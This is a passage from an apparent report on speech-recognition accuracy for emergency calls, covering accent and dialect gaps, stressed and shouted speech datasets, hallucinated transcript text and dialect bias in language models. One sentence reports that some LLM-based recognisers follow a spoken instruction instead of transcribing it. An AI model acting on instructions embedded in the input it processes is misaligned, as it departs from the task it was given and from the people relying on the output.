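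Gaps measured on international students may also be larger than those for long-settled residents. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found that recognisers generally made more errors when a speaker's first language differed more from English. The exception was Fair-Speech, a collection whose speakers all lived in the United States. Four listeners who tried to tell its native from its non-native speakers were right only 59% of the time, so many of the accents were probably mild.

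### When the gap shrinks but the ratio grows

Whether the accent gap is closing also depends on how it is measured. Take two invented recognisers:

| Recogniser | WER, standard accent | WER, other accent | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 2.0 |
| Newer | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3.0 |

In a 200-word call, the caller with the other accent now gets 24 errors instead of 60. The gap between this caller and a standard speaker has fallen from 30 errors to 16, but this caller used to get twice as many errors and now gets three times as many. Whether the gap has narrowed therefore depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

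A milder version of this occurs with real recognisers. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested twelve freely available models on role-played customer-service calls. Whisper large-v3, from 2023, had a WER of 9.9% for general American speakers and 20.1% for its worst group, Chinese speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an Alibaba model from 2026, had 5.0% for general American speakers and 11.1% for its worst group, Scottish speakers. The newer model has a smaller gap (6.1 points instead of 10.2) but a slightly higher ratio (2.2 instead of 2.0).

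Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared such measures on Dutch speech. They recommend breaking results down by group and reporting a relative difference:

relative difference = (group's WER − reference WER) / reference WER

where the reference is the group with the lowest WER. This is useful for comparing tests of unequal difficulty. For emergency calls, however, the absolute gap is the better guide, because it counts the extra wrong words that a call-taker has to deal with. A relative measure treats error rates of 1% and 3% as a worse disparity than 20% and 40%, although the second pair is far more dangerous for the disadvantaged caller.

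Even the absolute gap can mislead, as Patel and colleagues' own results show. They gave a small Whisper model extra training on recordings of native Dutch adults, then tested it on children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers talking to a machine. The average WER for these groups fell from about 56% to 49%, rising slightly only for non-native teenagers. But the WER for native adults in telephone conversations fell much further, from 54.1% to 22.7%. The average gap therefore grew from 1.6 points to 25.9, and the relative difference grew too. By either measure the original model was fairer, but only because its error rate was high for every group.

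Comparing ratios alone could lead to a similarly poor choice between two newer systems. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.2% for Black Americans and 9.4% for white Americans, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 8.5% and 2.8%. Whisper's ratio is much closer to equal, but Qwen would make fewer errors for Black speakers. An emergency centre should therefore look first at the WER of its worst-served callers and then at the absolute gap. The ratio is mainly useful for showing whether improvements reach everyone equally.

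### Recognisers tested in 2026

Most audits published in 2026 find smaller absolute gaps than Metzger and colleagues did, but few find no gap at all. The recordings of Beck and colleagues are the closest to telephone calls. In them, 156 people with 14 accents speak without a script over an internet voice connection. Nobody had published the recordings before, so developers are unlikely to have trained recognisers on them.

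Averaged over the twelve models, WER was 7.1% for general American speakers and 14.8% for Singaporeans, the group with the highest rate. By Metzger and colleagues' measure, the gap is 7.7 points, which is smaller than the average on any of their eight datasets, but the Singaporeans' error rate was still about twice the Americans'. The rate was around 14% for Chinese, Scottish and Indian speakers, 10.1% for speakers of African American English, and 6.2% for Australians, which was lower than for the Americans. Error rates would probably be higher for real callers, because most of the volunteers were in quiet homes and each had a separate audio channel.

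*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) found that real-world accents, emotion, noise and conversation cause recognition failures that tests on clean speech miss.

Error rates were much higher in *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used unscripted speech from YouTube. Scottish English was the hardest of its six accents for 12 of the 15 systems, and even the best of them had a WER of 23.7% on it. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 24.3%, more than double its 11.1% on the Scottish customer-service calls. Noise alone may not explain the increase, because the speakers and topics also differ. Still, a centre can't assume that results from quiet recordings will carry over to its own lines. The benchmark has no standard-accent speakers, so it can't show how much of the error is due to accent.

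The results do support the warning that newer recognisers can be worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, released in 2025, had a higher WER than the company's older Whisper large-v3 on all six accents. On Chinese-accented English, its WER was 66.1%, compared with 17.3% for Whisper. Choosing a product by its general reputation is also risky. Microsoft's Azure recogniser had a WER of 33% on Indian English, while most of the others were below 12%.

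Some systems come close to equal error rates across accents. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers on requests to financial voice assistants from southern English, Scottish, other British and non-British speakers. One version of NVIDIA's Nemotron had the same WER, 17.4%, for the southern English and Scottish groups, and its highest and lowest group WERs were 2.3 points apart. When Qwen3-ASR-1.7B processed the audio in chunks, the difference was 9.4 points, mainly because its WER for Scottish speakers was 22.2%. Since live transcription has to start before the caller has finished, a centre should test a recogniser in the mode it will use.

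### Language models that take in speech

In many newer systems, a large language model receives the audio directly, or after light processing, instead of working from a finished transcript. Ginjala and colleagues found no general sign that these models "correct" unfamiliar speech into something more standard, even though they learned mostly from standard written English. They compared five recognisers built around language models with three versions of Whisper and an older system, using short recordings that volunteers had read aloud. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the most equal error rates across accents, from 4.4% for Australians to 8.0% for African speakers. Whisper large-v3 had the least equal, from 3.6% for Canadians to 19.0% for Indian speakers, partly because it often added words that Indian speakers hadn't said.

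*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) is even more encouraging. Two speech-capable language models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed all the accents tested about equally well, with WERs between 5.8% and 9.1%. However, the voices were synthetic and may have been too easy to transcribe. Whisper small's WER also did not differ significantly by accent on these voices, but in Ginjala and colleagues' test with real speakers it ranged from 6.3% for Canadians to 20.3% for Africans.

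Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, also used synthetic voices, but report signs of unequal treatment in two closed-source models that reply in speech. They gave the models the same sentences in voices that differed in gender, age or accent, and compared how accurately the models answered spoken questions. Real differences may be larger, because the researchers regenerated any recording that a recogniser had trouble transcribing. For an emergency voice agent, this test is more informative than WER, since it measures whether the system gives the right answer.

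Background noise can also widen an accent gap that is small on clean audio. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER for Indian speakers from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER for Canadians fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports a larger effect for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose WER on clean audio was 6.7% for American speakers and 7.2% for Indian speakers. With added noise, the rates rose to 27.3% and 43.1%. The noisy results varied by roughly 8 to 12 points either way, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but testing only on clean audio would have missed almost all of it.

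## Recordings of shouted, frightened and emergency speech

The speakers in the accent audits were calm, and most were reading aloud, answering an interviewer's questions or playing the part of a customer. An emergency caller may be shouting, crying or out of breath. Researchers have made several collections of stress speech, which is speech changed by fear, pain, anger, shouting or heavy mental load, but most contain acted stress. Recordings of real emergencies are harder to obtain, and some contain professionals instead of callers.

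### What stress does to a voice

Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, and the throat, mouth and nose then shape the sound. In *Voice Stress Analysis* (2018), Van Puyvelde, Neyt and colleagues reviewed laboratory experiments and accident recordings and found that stress can affect every stage of this process.

Fast or irregular breathing forces a speaker to stop for air more often and in unusual places. The clearest evidence comes from exercise studies. In one, twelve people talked while cycling at half and then three-quarters of their maximum oxygen consumption. They said fewer syllables per breath and paused more often in the middle of phrases, but pronounced syllables as fast as before. A caller giving chest compressions probably speaks much the same way.

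Stress also tightens the muscle that stretches the vocal folds, which raises the pitch, and increases the air pressure below them, which makes the voice louder. The usual measure of pitch is fundamental frequency, the number of times per second the folds open and close, in hertz (Hz). Fifteen of the nineteen studies counted in *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (2025) found a significant rise in average pitch under stress. The effect depends on the kind of stress. In *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress* (2024), volunteers' pitch rose when they did mental arithmetic under pressure, but not when the other players in a computer ball game left them out.

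The effect on speed is less consistent. Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe an analysis of a few hundred calls to the police, in which frightened callers spoke faster and with a higher, more variable pitch. But a supervisor handling the New York blackout of 1977 slowed from 5.3 to 4.8 words per second.

Stress can also change vowels. The shape of the mouth and throat strengthens certain frequencies, called formants, which distinguish one vowel from another. In angry speech, the two lowest formants tend to rise and vowels last longer. In other kinds of stress, the changes differ between vowels and between people, and some studies find no change.

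### The pitch rise from 123.9 to 200.1 hertz

*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a proposal for Caribbean emergency centres, reports that pitch rose from 123.9 to 200.1 Hz in life-threatening emergencies. It describes the evidence as real recordings that include cockpit voice recorders and 911 calls, and cites the review by Van Puyvelde and colleagues. However, the review attributes these figures to a single pilot.

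The original paper, *Development of a Speech Analysis Protocol for Accident Investigation* (Cash, Brenner and Mayer, 1994), analysed a tape of one pilot's radio transmissions, first in routine flight and then in an emergency that, according to the review, ended in a helicopter crash. The pilot's average pitch rose by 62%, or about eight semitones, and the range of pitch more than doubled, from 124.2 to 297.3 Hz. The pilot said fewer syllables in each transmission but spoke at about the same speed.

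Other emergencies produced very different changes in pitch. In the cases Van Puyvelde and colleagues collected, one pilot's pitch rose from 101 to 123 Hz and another's from 208 to 432 Hz. Before one crash, the pilot's pitch rose at the first incident, while the co-pilot's rose sharply only at the last one. A pilot who was short of oxygen spoke at a lower pitch than usual just before a fatal crash. In the New York blackout, which was serious but not life-threatening, the system operator's pitch fell only from 138 to 136 Hz.

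The 62% rise is therefore well documented but not typical of emergency callers. Pilots, unlike most callers, are also used to speaking on the radio under pressure. Software that treated high pitch as the sign of an emergency could miss people who sound like the blackout operator.

### Why training on calm speech is a problem

Most training data for speech recognisers is calm speech. When a caller shouts "kitchen", the vowels may be longer, higher-pitched and shaped differently than in nearly every "kitchen" in that data. A gasp in the middle of an address could also make the software split the address into two utterances and lose the context that would have helped it recognise the second half.

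A higher pitch also leaves less evidence about the vowels. A vowel consists of the fundamental frequency and its multiples, called harmonics, and a formant shows up only where it has a harmonic to strengthen. The narrow band of a traditional phone line carries 25 harmonics at the helicopter pilot's normal pitch of 123.9 Hz, but only 15 at 200.1 Hz. The formants are then harder to locate, and stress may also have moved them.

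This limit needn't be permanent. People understand high-pitched voices, including children's, and a recogniser could learn to do so if somebody recorded and transcribed enough examples.

### Acted, induced and real stress

The best-known early collection, SUSAS (Speech Under Simulated and Actual Stress), dates from the 1990s and consists mainly of single words from aircraft communication. Speakers said them in acted styles, such as angry or loud, and also during demanding tasks and on amusement-park rides. The rides caused real physical stress, but the speakers had chosen to go on them and had only a short list of words to say.

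The Linguistic Data Consortium, an American organisation that distributes speech data, made the SAFE-T recordings to imitate communication between firefighters and other first responders. Volunteers solved problems together in a game while background noise made them raise their voices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used these recordings in its OpenSAT tests, in which research teams compete at transcribing speech, detecting when someone is speaking and finding keywords. The speech is spontaneous and sounds urgent, but no lives were at risk.

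To record BERSt, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025, *BERSting at the Screams*) hired 98 professional actors to speak and shout into their own smartphones at home. Jin and colleagues knew of no complete set of real conversations between bystanders and ambulance crews, so they wrote scripts for TeleEMS, their 911 prototype. They took pairs of symptoms from national ambulance records and added phrases that callers commonly use. Volunteers read the scripts into a phone, a pair of smart glasses and a professional microphone, which produced 480 recordings with no deliberate distress.

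Two other collections come from real emergency work. CEMO contains calls to a French emergency centre, and researchers have used it mainly to study emotion. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues collected 46 hours of transcribed police radio traffic from Chicago for *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024).

| Collection | Who speaks | Where the stress comes from | Main use |
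|---|---|---|---|
| SUSAS | Volunteers and helicopter pilots | Acting, tasks, rides and flights | Studying changes in the voice and their effect on recognition |
| SAFE-T | Volunteers | A game played in noise | NIST's OpenSAT tests |
| BERSt | 98 actors | Acting | Testing speech and emotion recognition |
| TeleEMS | Four volunteers | None, as they read from scripts | Testing recognition and symptom extraction |
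| Chicago police radio | Officers and dispatchers | Real police work, much of it routine | Testing speech recognition |
| CEMO | Emergency callers | Real emergencies | Testing emotion recognition |

Acted collections are especially useful for measuring errors because an actor can say the same sentence calmly and then in terror, so any difference in WER comes from the voice. In real calls, calm and frightened speech also differs in wording, length and background noise, and often comes from different people.

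### BERSt: the same phrases spoken and shouted

Tuttösí and colleagues gave their actors 14 phrases that make little sense, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps". For each recording, an app chose a phrase and one of seven emotions (neutral, anger, joy, fear, disgust, surprise or sadness). The actor had to speak, shout and scream the phrase. Listeners had trouble telling shouts from screams, so the published recordings are labelled only as shouted or not shouted.

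The actors repeated this with the phone in 19 positions, first next to the face, then at the hip, in a pocket and in a bag, and then further away, until it was on the other side of a wall. Some positions had the phone face down or a hand over the microphone. After cleaning, the collection had 4,526 clips, or about 3.75 hours.

The researchers tested five recognisers without extra training. The table gives the WER of three: Whisper turbo, NVIDIA's FastConformer and wav2vec 2.0. Whisper turbo, a faster version of Whisper large-v3, made the fewest errors overall, and wav2vec 2.0 made the most.

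| Recordings | Whisper turbo | FastConformer | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.3% | 34.4% | 70.3% |
| Disgust | 23.3% | 34.7% | 68.7% |
| Anger | 26.0% | 40.5% | 75.5% |
| Joy | 30.2% | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| Surprise | 32.9% | 46.7% | 81.8% |
| Fear | 34.1% | 45.4% | 82.6% |
| Sadness | 39.1% | 39.1% | 74.2% |
| Not shouted | 23.3% | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| Shouted | 37.4% | 52.3% | 94.8% |
| Near the body | 22.4% | 33.7% | 65.3% |
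| 1–2 metres away | 26.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Other side of the room | 32.1% | 44.4% | 85.4% |
| Outside the room | 45.3% | 53.4% | 92.9% |

Shouting raised Whisper turbo's word error rate (WER) by 14 percentage points, or about one more error in every seven words, and raised the other two recognisers' rates by more. Fear added about 11 or 12 points to the neutral rate for all three. Distance had the largest effect on Whisper turbo, whose WER doubled between the nearest and farthest positions. Callers sometimes put the phone down, for example to free both hands for a patient, and may then have to shout across the room.

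Sadness was the hardest emotion for Whisper turbo, but not for the other models. People who cleaned the data noticed that many actors played sadness as loud sobbing, which sounded rather like anger or joy. Nobody has yet checked whether listeners hear the intended emotions, so the label "fear" means only that an actor was trying to sound afraid.

These rates are a poor forecast for emergency calls, where error rates could be higher or lower. Whisper turbo's WER was 17.9% even for neutral speech that was not shouted, with the phone near the body. Covered microphones probably contributed, and so did the phrases, because a recogniser can't use context to predict "zebra cats walking on lamps". Most of what a caller says is more predictable, apart from names and addresses. However, the researchers removed clips in which the phone had picked up only noise, so the averages exclude the worst failures.

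The rate for fear is an average over shouted and spoken clips at all distances. The published results don't break it down further, so they don't show how much fear adds once a caller is already shouting. The actors used the same phrases for every emotion, however, so the results do show that the voice alone can cause many errors.

### Why neutral speech is not always the easiest

The results of an earlier study, *ASR and Emotional Speech* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), seem to contradict BERSt. The study tested four recognisers on existing collections of emotional speech. In IEMOCAP, a set of scripted and improvised dialogues recorded in a laboratory, the WER was higher for neutral speech (36.3%) than for sad speech (29.5%) or angry speech (22.8%), though happy speech had the highest WER (38.9%). In scenes from the television series *Friends*, neutral speech also had a higher WER (58.3%)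 than angry speech (52.7%), and about the same as fearful speech (58.6%).

The researchers attribute this to utterance length, because short utterances give a recogniser little context. In the IEMOCAP dialogues, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 46.4% on utterances of up to ten words and 25.0% on the longest. Angry people tend to speak for longer, and 44.8% of the angry utterances were short, compared with 60.5% of the neutral ones.

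Utterance length probably explains part of the difference in WER between neutral and angry speech, but it can't explain all of it. Utterances longer than ten words had an average WER of about 29%, 17 points lower than short ones. The share of short utterances was 16 percentage points higher in neutral speech than in angry speech, which would account for less than 3 points (16% of 17) of the 13.5-point difference. Some of the remainder may come from what people said, since each emotion had different sentences, and some from how they said it. An angry actor may speak more clearly than one making small talk.

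Munot and Nenkova (2019), in *Emotion Impacts Speech Recognition Performance*, had already found that angry speech was comparatively easy to transcribe. They tested IBM, Google and Amazon recognisers on three collections in which actors said the same sentences with different emotions. Fearful speech was among the hardest to transcribe in two of the collections. In one of those two, angry speech was the easiest after neutral speech, and in the third collection it was easier than neutral speech. These systems are long out of date, but results on BERSt follow a similar order, with anger closer to neutral than fear is.

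Munot and Nenkova also looked at improvised dialogues that led up to an emotional sentence. They had no human transcripts of these, so they measured the disagreement among the three recognisers' transcripts. It ranged only from 18.8% for sad dialogues to 23.5% for happy ones, and the differences between emotions were not statistically significant. Much of each dialogue was unemotional. The same is true of many emergency calls, where a caller may scream one sentence and give the address steadily in the next.

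The two sets of results are compatible. Fear and shouting make recognition worse when the words are identical, but the length and content of what people say can outweigh the effect of the voice when the words differ. Emergency calls can be difficult to recognise both because callers are frightened or shouting and because call-takers ask questions that invite short answers. The average WER for a whole call may therefore be much lower than the WER for the few seconds when the caller was most frightened.

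Emotion also affects a recogniser's confidence scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that one end-to-end recogniser gave an average score of 0.97 to the words it got right and 0.87 to those it got wrong. An older system separated them better, at 0.95 and 0.70. Both gave higher scores to short angry utterances than to short neutral ones, which fits the lower error rate for the angry ones. But because the end-to-end recogniser's wrong words still averaged 0.87, a call centre can't rely on low scores to expose every mistake.

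### Police radio and the limits of human listeners

The Chicago recordings show that emergency speech can be hard to recognise even when the speakers are trained. They contain 62,080 utterances from police officers and dispatchers over noisy radio, many of them short and full of codes and numbers. Without extra training, the recognisers that Srivastava and colleagues tested got about half the words wrong. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 50.8%, and the best of the others had 47.5%.

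The researchers then fine-tuned an NVIDIA recogniser by training it further on 33 hours of the police recordings, and its WER fell to 27.3%. Its WER was nearly as low, at 30% to 31%, on two dispatch zones not included in its training data. Fine-tuning removed many errors in local codes and numbers. Before fine-tuning, common mistakes included transcribing "four" as "for", and Whisper tended to turn "two" into "twenty" and "six" into "sixty", which would be serious in a street address.

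Human transcribers disagreed with one another almost as much. When the researchers scored one person's transcript against another's, the median WER was 25.9% for professional transcribers and 28.9% for the university's own. In about 13% of the utterances, a transcriber marked at least one stretch as unintelligible.

The figures for the recogniser and the human transcribers are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the software now understands police radio as well as people do. The transcribers heard long recordings, with context, while the recogniser received one utterance at a time. Different spellings also counted as disagreements. More importantly, the human figure shows that the reference transcripts are uncertain. If two careful listeners differ on a quarter of the words, some of the recogniser's 27.3% may be errors in the reference, but the amount is unknown.

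These results also do not carry over directly to callers. Officers take turns strictly, use set phrases and know the streets, but callers do not reliably do any of these. The benefit of training on local recordings probably does carry over, provided a centre can obtain and transcribe them.

### Recognising emotion on real calls

Even when a transcript is unreliable, software might detect that the caller is in distress. Speech emotion recognition labels a recording with an emotion such as "anger" or "fear", mostly from the sound of the voice. Galbraith and colleagues cite a test by Deschamps-Berger and colleagues in which accuracy was 63% on IEMOCAP's laboratory dialogues but 45.6% on real emergency calls.

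One likely reason for the fall in accuracy is that acted emotion is usually clearer than real emotion, and a real caller may be frightened, angry and relieved within a minute. IEMOCAP is also in English and was recorded in a quiet room, while CEMO consists of French telephone calls. "Accuracy" here means agreement with labels that people chose after listening, and people often disagree about what a caller feels. The size of the fall is therefore weak evidence about any one cause, but the fall does show that a laboratory score can't be relied on to predict performance on an emergency line.

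BERSt was harder still. The best of three emotion recognisers was right 32.2% of the time after extra training on the collection, while guessing among the seven emotions would score about 14%. One ready-made system, limited to four emotions, labelled most clips as anger and only two as sadness. It was also much worse at identifying neutral speech when the actor shouted. A call-taker's screen might therefore show a caller as angry when she is raising her voice to reach a phone on the floor.

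### Why real calls are scarce

The obvious remedy is to test on real emergency calls, which many centres already record, but these recordings are hard to share. A typical call contains a name, an address and details of somebody's health, and often concerns a patient who isn't the caller. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives health information special protection. Researchers need explicit consent or another legal basis, such as the regulation's provisions for scientific research, along with safeguards. In the United States, some states release 911 recordings on request, while others restrict them.

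Consent to keep emergency calls for research is hard to obtain. Nobody can reasonably ask a woman whose husband has stopped breathing whether a university may keep the recording. Asking her months later may distress her, and her husband, whose medical details are on the recording, may no longer be alive to give his own consent. People who agree may also differ from those who refuse or can't be found, so the collected calls may not be typical.

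Removing identifying details doesn't solve the problem either. A voice can identify a person even with the name cut out. Names and addresses are also the most important words for an emergency recogniser to get right, and a collection without them couldn't test how well it handles them.

Police radio is easier to study because anyone can listen to much of it. Srivastava and colleagues downloaded their recordings from a public website, but they let transcribers hear the audio only on secure computers or over a secure connection. They also advised transcribers to pause if the content upset them. Researchers who want the collection must accept terms of use and describe their project, and the university reviews each request by hand.

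These obstacles apply more to publishing calls than to testing recognisers on them. A centre that already holds recordings lawfully might be able to have its own staff transcribe a sample and run a recogniser on it without the audio leaving the building, though it would still need a legal basis for this new use. Some centres and their suppliers may already have done this, but others can't use the results unless they are published.

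### A frightened caller who speaks a dialect

None of these collections provides error rates for different dialects under real distress. The Chicago researchers sampled their recordings by district and time of day, not by the speakers' dialect. Published work on CEMO concerns emotion in French callers. The BERSt actors came from Canada, the United States, Britain, Ireland and Australia, and 26 of them had non-native accents, but Tuttösí and colleagues have not labelled the regional accents or reported results by accent. They list each actor's first language, so researchers could compare native and non-native speakers when they shout. That would be a useful start, although the distress would be acted and the 26 actors had a dozen first languages between them.

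Measuring how dialect and stress combine requires four error rates from comparable recordings: standard speakers when calm and when stressed, and dialect speakers when calm and when stressed. The quantity of interest is the change in the accent gap:

change in gap = (dialect, stressed − standard, stressed) − (dialect, calm − standard, calm)

If the result is zero, stress adds the same number of errors for everyone. If it is positive, stress adds more errors for dialect speakers. Researchers have measured three of these four rates, though on different recordings. They have not measured the rate for dialect speakers under stress.

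In BERSt, shouting raised Whisper turbo's word error rate from 23.3% to 37.4%, which can be read as an increase of 14.1 points or as a multiplication by 1.6. In Beck and colleagues' call-centre recordings, the rate was 7.1% for general American speakers and 14.8% for Singaporeans, a gap of 7.7 points. Adding 14.1 points to both rates would leave that gap unchanged, while multiplying both by 1.6 would widen it to roughly 12 points.

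| Assumption | General American, shouting | Singaporean, shouting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting adds 14.1 points | 21.2% | 28.9% | 7.7 points |
| Shouting multiplies errors by 1.6 | 11.4% | 23.8% | 12.4 points |

The calculation shows only that the published evidence is compatible with both an unchanged gap and one more than 50% larger. These results are not predictions, because the two studies used different speakers, recognisers and material.

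Distress could plausibly widen the gap in error rates between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise to recordings, one recogniser's error rate rose for Indian speakers but not for Canadians. Shouting might have a similar effect if unfamiliar pronunciation leaves a recogniser with less margin for error. Galbraith and colleagues also argue that stress makes Caribbean speakers shift towards creole, though they have not tested this on emergency calls. But the gap could also shrink if callers who fear being misunderstood speak more slowly and carefully, or if loud shouting distorts speech so badly that accents sound more alike.

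Because the BERSt results hold for all five recognisers, it is reasonable to infer that a frightened dialect speaker will usually get a worse transcript than when calm. The same caller will probably also get a worse transcript than an equally frightened speaker of the standard variety, though this is less certain. The evidence doesn't support any particular error rate. A supplier who quotes one from calm accented speech, or from shouted speech by actors with unlabelled accents, has not tested the frightened dialect speech that an emergency centre needs to know about.

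## Invented text and misread dialect: errors that word counts miss

Word error rate (WER) reflects some serious failures weakly or not at all, so a supplier could quote an accurate rate for frightened dialect speakers and still leave an emergency centre exposed to them. Speech recognisers sometimes add fluent sentences that nobody spoke, and language models can misinterpret dialect even when every word of the transcript is right. A faulty transcript may also change what its reader thinks of the caller.

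### How a recogniser fills a silence

Many modern recognisers produce a transcript one word at a time. The probability of each word depends on both the audio and the words already written:

P(transcript | audio) = P(word 1 | audio) × P(word 2 | word 1, audio) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, audio) × …

When a caller speaks clearly, the audio largely determines the next word. When she falls silent or puts the phone down beside a patient, the audio carries little information, so the software predicts the next word mainly from the preceding text. It should end the transcript there, but if more text is more probable than stopping, it keeps writing, and each added word makes the next one easier to predict.

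Whisper's invented text often resembles the end of an online video, such as "Thank you for watching!", probably because its training data included subtitles like this over music or silence. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes related failures in recognisers built around large language models. Some repeatedly output the same phrase, and some follow a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

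### Whisper in 2023

Koenecke, who led the 2020 audit of Black and white speakers, later worked with Choi and other colleagues to measure invented text in transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper service (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). They used interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and transcribed them in April and May 2023. Invented text usually differed from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for segments whose two transcripts disagreed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand.

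They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

The researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, for example because they contained invented violence, a false name or a false illness. When one speaker gave the dimensions of a deck, Whisper added a location on "Caterham Avenue". When another said that someone had to call the fire department, it added a "blood-soaked stroller". In an emergency transcript, these additions would look like an address and a sign of injury.

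Such additions hardly affect WER. The segments averaged about 14 words, so if each invented passage had ten words, together they would raise WER by only about one percentage point (1.4% × 10 / 14).

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed to the invented text. Stretches with no speech, or only very faint speech, made up 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the average control segment. They estimated that this difference alone would raise the control group's rate of invented text from 1.2% to about 1.5%, which is a good part of the gap between the groups, though the estimate is imprecise.

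*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about silence, although its transcripts date from October 2023. The researchers confirmed invented text in 56 Whisper transcripts, only three of them from control speakers. When they edited a subset of the recordings, for example by adding seconds of silence, Whisper invented text for 65 control files and 85 aphasia files. People without a speech disorder are therefore also at risk if their recordings contain enough silence.

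Neither study shows whether Whisper invents more text for dialect speakers. Only 27 of the 437 people in the earlier study were African American, and its estimate is consistent with their odds of invented text being anywhere from about a third to about double those of white speakers. Dialect could matter indirectly if callers who expect to be misunderstood pause more, but nobody has tested this.

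OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and that December only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same segments through other companies' recognisers, found no invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had picked the segments for Whisper's failures. But Mei and colleagues tested a wider set of recordings and also found invented text only in Whisper, so the conclusion was reasonable at the time.

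### Invented text in newer recognisers

In *HALAS* (2026), people marked invented text in transcripts of real speech from seven modern recognisers, and all seven had produced some. The recognisers often produced similar invented phrases, so a filter for the most common ones might help, but existing detection methods did not reliably find invented text.

Other researchers test systems on recordings that contain no speech, so the correct transcript is empty. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 86.9% of such clips. An earlier test, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40.3%, so the result evidently depends heavily on the choice of clips and settings. In *Whisper-Aware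 LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files and FunASR for 29.3%.

Most emergency calls contain plenty of speech, so these percentages are not forecasts for them. Telephone conversations are a closer comparison. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two speech-capable language models, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral. They rarely invented text for parliamentary speeches, but did so in up to 20% of cases for CALLHOME, a collection of noisier telephone conversations. Automatic scores determined which outputs counted as invented, so some of that 20% may be severely misrecognized speech.

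An invented sentence can also be too ordinary to attract attention. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed a recording with no intelligible speech as "She asked if I had seen the movie." A call-taker could easily believe a sentence like this, but would probably ignore one thanking viewers.

Several fixes reduce invented text but don't eliminate it. Aparin and colleagues found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that accompany invented text and shifted the activity away from them. This cut the rate of invented text on their non-speech clips from 86.9% to 27.3%, but made Whisper slightly less accurate on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80%, and the modified recogniser in *Whisper-Aware LLM* wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise files.

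A simpler repair is to put a speech detector in front of the recogniser so that silence never reaches it. But the detector can also discard whispers, as happened in the dictation tests described earlier, and that is dangerous for a caller who is hiding from an intruder. Putting the caller and call-taker on separate audio channels probably gives the recogniser more opportunities to invent text, because each channel is silent whenever the other person talks. A centre should therefore test its whole set-up on whispered calls, open lines where nobody speaks, and long pauses.

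### The same request in two dialects

Invented text comes from the recogniser, but a language model that processes the transcript can also make errors, even when the transcript is perfect. Researchers test whether dialect is the cause by using paired prompts, which give a model the same request in two dialects, and comparing the answers. One pair in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) is "I have had tremors for a week" and "I been having tremors for a week". If both prompts state the same facts, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the wording.

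It is difficult to reword a problem in another dialect without changing the facts. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. Other people then checked that no essential information had changed. The resulting test, ReDial, has known correct answers, so nobody has to judge how good a response sounds.

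In tests that Lin and colleagues ran in late 2024, the models' average share of correct answers fell from 59.7% in standard English to 52.9% in African American English. The share fell from 83.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o and from 89.2% to 86.6% for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's overall drop came from the planning tasks, which make up a fifth of ReDial. Its score on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Prompting it to work step by step shrank the overall gap from 11.6 points to 4.3, which suggests that GPT-4o could often interpret the dialect correctly but did not use the information properly when it answered immediately. The same instruction widened the gap for the older GPT-4, so it is not a reliable fix.

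### Judgements about the speaker

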